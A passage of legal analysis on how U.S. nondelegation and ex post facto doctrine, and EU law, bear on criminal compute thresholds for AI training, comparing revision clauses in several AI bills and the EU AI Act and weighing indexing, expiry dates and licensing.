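The closest case to a moving AI threshold is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Touby v. United States* (1991), which concerned altered drugs of the kind that the 1986 Analogue Act covered. Officials usually needed 6 to 12 months to add a new drug to the government's list of controlled drugs. In 1984 Congress let the Attorney General list a drug temporarily after 30 days' notice if necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to public safety. The Drug Enforcement Administration used this power in 1987 to list a drug known as Euphoria. While the temporary order was in force, agents found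 a working drug laboratory in the home of Daniel and Lyrissa Touby, who were later convicted of making Euphoria.

The Toubys argued that an official who writes criminal rules needs more specific guidance than an intelligible principle. The Court admitted that its earlier cases were "not entirely clear" on this and left the question open, because the drug statute was specific enough under either standard. It also saw no constitutional problem in letting the Attorney General both list drugs and prosecute people for making them.

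*Gundy v. United States* (2019) showed that support for such delegation had weakened. A 2006 Act required sex offenders to register and punished failure to do so with up to ten years in prison. It left the Attorney General to specify how the duty applied to people convicted before it passed, such as Herman Gundy. The Court upheld Gundy's conviction by five votes to three, but only four justices agreed on the reasoning. They read the Act as requiring the Attorney General to register these earlier offenders as soon as feasible. The fifth, Justice Alito, said he would support reconsidering the test if a majority were willing. Justice Gorsuch's dissent, which Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Thomas joined, would have let officials fill in details or find facts, but not decide policy.

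The Court has not since adopted Gorsuch's stricter test. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it rejected a challenge to a telecoms subsidy programme by six votes to three, as SCOTUSblog reported. It said that Congress must set both the general policy and the boundaries of an agency's authority, and that how much discretion is acceptable depends on how much power the agency has. Clark (2026) reports in *Supreme Court rebuffs bid to curb EPA climate authority* that the justices turned away another challenge in June 2026, over a rule on heat-trapping chemicals.

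On 7 December 2026 the Supreme Court also declined to hear the criminal case of Gregory Pheasant, who had ridden a dirt bike on federal land in Nevada at night without a lit taillight. A 1976 Act lets the Interior Secretary regulate the management, use and protection of public lands, and makes knowing and wilful breaches of those regulations punishable by up to a year in prison. The Secretary had written the taillight rule. Judge Miller (2025), writing for a federal appeals court in *USA v. Pheasant*, had reinstated the charge, reasoning that Congress and not the agency had created the offence. Two judges of that court wanted a stricter test for criminal rules, and one of them thought Congress had to define the prohibited act itself.

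Gorsuch, the only dissenter, expressed "regret" that the Supreme Court would not take the case (Naham, 2026, *Gorsuch alarmed by 'shift' in 'criminal lawmaking' power to presidency, expresses 'regret'*). Raw Story's *Rogue Trump justice turns on colleagues over president's power to make crimes* (2026) quotes his concern about a president, or a Cabinet member the president controls, deciding both what is a federal crime and whom to prosecute for it.

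A refusal to hear a case does not decide the legal question, so the looser test still applies and a delegated AI threshold would probably survive a challenge today. But the taillight offence carries a maximum of one year, while the AI bills provide for ten or twenty. Chip export controls combine an agency's figures with a 20-year maximum, but courts allow Congress more latitude in foreign affairs than they might for a limit on training inside the United States. A careful drafter would try to satisfy Gorsuch's test as well.

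### A threshold modelled on the temporary drug list

The U.S. Supreme Court decided *Touby* on the basis of the restrictions on the Attorney General's power to list drugs temporarily. Before listing a drug, the Attorney General had to find an imminent hazard, consider how widely the drug was abused and its risk to public health, and take account of any comments from the Health Secretary. The order lapsed after a year, or after 18 months if permanent listing was under way. Nobody could challenge the order directly in court during that time, but the Court accepted that a defendant could challenge it at trial. Justice Marshall, in a separate opinion joined by Justice Blackmun, thought the Constitution required this defence.

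Congress could let an official lower an AI threshold on similar terms. Suppose a statute sets the figure at 10^26 operations and allows an official to lower it, but never below 10^25. The official would first have to test models trained with compute between the old and new figures and find that they can cause a catastrophe of a kind the statute describes. The lower figure would lapse after 18 months unless Congress adopted it, and an accused developer could argue at trial that the evidence did not support the finding. Congress would set the penalty and the range, and the official would mainly find facts. Gorsuch's dissent in *Gundy* suggested that *Touby* could be understood in much the same way.

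Lowering the compute figure could affect dozens of companies on the same day, whereas a drug order covers one substance. The statute should therefore require much more than 30 days' notice.

### How the laws and bills allow revision

The FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security change its 10^26 figure by regulation, but only to "increase" it. The text from the U.S. House of Representatives requires the Under Secretary to review the figure at least every two years, decide whether an increase is warranted and publish the reasons. An increase takes effect at least 180 days after final publication and applies only to obligations that arise from then on.

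The criteria for revision can justify a lower figure than the Under Secretary has the power to set. The figure must track catastrophic risk, and the Under Secretary must take algorithmic efficiency into account, so better algorithms are a reason to lower it. Suppose a model that can help someone make a pathogen takes 10^26 operations to train in December 2026, and the compute needed halves every 8 months. After two years, 1.25 × 10^25 operations will be enough. The criteria then point to a figure of about that size, but the Under Secretary can't go below 10^26, which is eight times as high. Even if the halving time is 16 months, 3.5 × 10^25 operations will be enough after two years, and a figure of 10^26 will be almost three times too high.

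An increase may also be hard to undo. Suppose the Under Secretary raises the figure to 3 × 10^26 to spare harmless models, and a developer then trains a dangerous one with 2 × 10^26. Repealing the increase would lower the figure, and it is unclear whether a power to "increase" allows that.

Because officials may only raise the figure, their decisions can remove developers from the law's scope but can't turn lawful training into a crime. This avoids most of the legal objections about notice, retroactivity and delegation, but Congress has to pass a new Act each time it wants to lower the figure.

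S. 5616, a U.S. Senate bill, gave officials no power to change the figure. The Secretary of Commerce would have sent Congress any recommended changes at least every two years, based on models' ability to pose the weapons and cyber risks that the bill addressed. The drafting was confusing because the bill's definition applied "except as provided in" a paragraph headed "Alternate definition", which contained only the duty to make recommendations. A prosecutor could not have relied on a recommendation unless Congress had enacted it.

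Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, Congress would have to approve the Energy Secretary's new definition by joint resolution. Like a new Act, that requires votes in both houses and the President's signature (or enough votes to override a veto). Congress could not use a quicker vote in one house instead, because the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress must follow the full procedure to change people's legal rights and duties. But it could set a deadline for the vote to keep a proposed figure from waiting years in committee.

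The AI Kill Switch Act provides for annual updates to its definitions of covered technology and companies. The Secretary of Homeland Security would also determine whether a model met the bill's $100 million trigger. This wide discretion is easier to accept because the bill's penalties are civil. If Congress added a prison term, it would need to give the Secretary much clearer limits.

The EU's AI Act requires the Commission to raise or lower the Act's 10^25 figure when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example when algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. The Commission does this through a delegated act, a measure that can change only non-essential parts of a law. The European Parliament or the Council can block the act within three months, and can extend that period by another three. If a prison sentence depended on the figure, the figure would arguably be an essential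 part of the law, and the Commission could not change it this way.

| Law or bill | Who can change the figure | Permitted change | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Under Secretary of Commerce | Increase only | At least every two years |
| S. 5616 | Congress, with the Commerce Secretary's recommendations | Any | At least every two years |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Energy Secretary, with a joint resolution | Any | Not fixed |
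| AI Kill Switch Act | Officials | Updated definitions | Every year |
| EU AI Act | Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | Any | When necessary |

Erben and colleagues would lower a threshold only as a last resort, because the lower figure could cover many older models that are no longer near the frontier. They suggest that a reduction might have to apply only to models developed after a certain date. The statute would then have to define when a model counts as "developed".

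### A run that begins before the limit falls

Suppose a statute bans training above 10^26 operations, and a developer starts a run that it plans to end at 8 × 10^25. The run uses 10^24 operations a day, so it will take 80 days. Partway through, the limit falls to 5 × 10^25. Whether the developer is criminally liable depends on which act the statute makes a crime and, for one such act, on the day the limit changes.

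| The new limit applies to | Limit falls on day 40, after 4 × 10^25 | Limit falls on day 60, after 6 × 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that start after the change | Developer may finish | Developer may finish |
| Runs that cross the limit after the change | Developer must stop on day 50 | Developer may finish, having crossed lawfully on day 50 |
| Models released after the change | Developer may finish but not release | Developer may finish but not release |

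A rule based on the start of the run gives the best notice, because the developer knows the limit before it commits any money. But developers could rush to start runs before the change, or keep adding to an old run for years. The statute could prevent this by protecting only the compute the developer had already declared to the agency, and only for six months.

A rule that punishes crossing the limit can be harsh. If the limit falls to 5 × 10^25 on day 40, the developer has to abandon a run on which it has already spent about $94 million at recent rental prices. This is not retroactive punishment, since the developer would cross the new limit only after the change. If the limit falls on day 60, the developer has already passed 5 × 10^25 lawfully, and a court could not convict it for that crossing. The developer is therefore better off if it has used more compute by the time the limit falls.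 Congress could remove this oddity by banning any further training above the new limit, so the developer would have to stop on day 60.

The ban on *ex post facto* laws should apply in the same way whether Congress or an official lowered the figure. In *Peugh v. United States* (2013), the Supreme Court applied the ban to sentencing guidelines written by a commission.

If the crime is releasing the model, the new limit can apply to a model whose training was lawful, because the release is a later act. Congress could probably ban continued possession too. In *Samuels v. McCurdy* (1925), the Supreme Court let Georgia seize alcohol that a man had bought lawfully before the state banned possession, because he still had it afterwards. But a company cannot recall weights it has already published, so a release rule should apply only to models that a developer first releases after the change. The rule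 should also cover the developer's own internal use, which may be as dangerous as release.

Long notice would prevent most of these difficulties. Erben and colleagues say that training usually takes two to six months, so a 180-day notice period would let almost every run already in progress finish before a lower figure took effect. But if the compute needed for a dangerous capability halves every 8 months, it would fall by another 40% during that period. Erben and colleagues suggest publishing a projected range for future thresholds, so that developers can plan ahead, and changing the figure at short notice only in extraordinary circumstances. For a criminal law, an order against one dangerous model would be a fairer response to an emergency than suddenly changing the threshold for every developer.

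### Old offences after the limit rises

Suppose a company secretly trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations in 2027, when the limit is 10^26. In 2028 the limit rises to 2 × 10^26, and in 2029 the company goes on trial.

In the United States, a developer that broke a compute threshold would probably still be guilty if the threshold were later raised. At common law, the repeal of a criminal statute ended any prosecution that was not yet final. Congress reversed this in 1871 with a general saving statute, which preserves penalties for earlier breaches unless the repealing Act expressly cancels them. The saving statute refers to the repeal of statutes, but the Supreme Court reached the same result for regulations in *United States v. Hark* (1944). The Court allowed the prosecution of people accused of breaking a wartime limit on beef prices, even though the government had since revoked the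 limit, because the Act behind it remained in force.

The FRONTIER Act also preserves obligations that arose before an increase in the figure, but its effect on emergency orders is less clear. If the Secretary of Commerce has suspended a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations and the figure then rises to 2 × 10^26, the developer probably has to obey the order until it expires, but the Secretary might not be able to renew it because the model would no longer be a frontier model.

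Under European law, the accused generally benefits if the law becomes more lenient before final judgment. This principle, called *lex mitior*, is in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, and the European Court of Human Rights recognised it in *Scoppola v. Italy (No. 2)* (2009). The UN's International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights contains a similar rule, but the United States opted out of that rule when it ratified the treaty.

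The company would therefore have a good argument for acquittal in Europe, though the principle has limits. In *Paoletti* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice held that Italy could still punish people for helping Romanians enter illegally before Romania joined the EU. Accession had given Romanians the right to enter, but it had not changed the offence itself. A prosecutor might argue that raising the compute figure likewise changes only the circumstances, but that argument is weak if the figure is part of the offence. Germany also makes an exception for laws meant to last only a limited time, so a temporary compute limit there could still support a conviction after it expired.

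Whether the company deserves punishment depends on why the limit rose. If officials concluded that models of this size had never been dangerous, there is little reason to imprison anyone for training one in 2027. If the limit rose because defences had improved since then, the original run may have been a serious risk. The saving statute allows Congress to release earlier offenders, so an Act that raises the figure should state whether it releases them and why.

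### Indexing, expiry dates and licensing

With an automatic index, Congress would not have to vote on each change. Erben and colleagues, like Kumar and Manning, consider a threshold set at a tenth of the largest known training run. If that run used 10^27 operations and a company then announced one of 3 × 10^27, the threshold would rise from 10^26 to 3 × 10^26. They warn that such an index could make planning difficult, encourage companies to time their announcements to move the threshold, and miss improvements in algorithms. In criminal law, it would also make one company's guilt depend on another company's announcement, which might be false.

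Congress could instead write a falling schedule into the statute. If the limit started at 10^26 and Congress assumed a 16-month halving time, it would fall to 5.9 × 10^25 after one year, 3.5 × 10^25 after two and 2.1 × 10^25 after three. Everyone would know the figures in advance, and no official would have to choose them. The assumed rate may be wrong, and a limit that falls too fast could send people to prison for training harmless models, so it makes sense to assume slow progress when setting a criminal limit. Linking the schedule to a published measure of algorithmic efficiency would be more accurate in theory, but researchers do not agree on one, so whoever calculated it would in effect set the limit.

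An expiry date forces Congress to reconsider the figure. The $10,000 cash-reporting limit has stayed the same since 1972 partly because nothing forced a decision. But if a criminal AI threshold expired during a political deadlock, training above it would become lawful, however dangerous the models were. Expiry dates are therefore better suited to temporary reductions in the threshold, after which the ordinary limit would return. The saving statute also covers temporary statutes that expire, so people who offended before the expiry could still be punished.

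Licensing makes the figure less important. Developers would need a licence, much as the shepherds in *Grimaud* needed a permit, and the crime would be training without one or wilfully breaking its conditions. Congress could set a fairly low compute threshold for needing a licence and leave it unchanged for longer, while the agency updated the safety conditions as algorithms improved. Each developer would receive the new conditions directly, which gives better notice than a change in a general regulation. Federal law already requires agencies, in most cases, to warn licence holders in writing and give them a chance to comply before revoking a licence.

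However, licensing gives officials more power than any of the revision clauses. An agency could stop a developer by failing to process its application, or could favour politically connected companies. Congress would need to specify when the agency must grant a licence, set a deadline for decisions and let developers appeal to a court. The agency would also need enough staff to handle the growing number of models above a low threshold. A falling schedule would be simpler for a duty to notify and test. Licensing is easier to justify if Congress believes that some models are too dangerous to train without permission.
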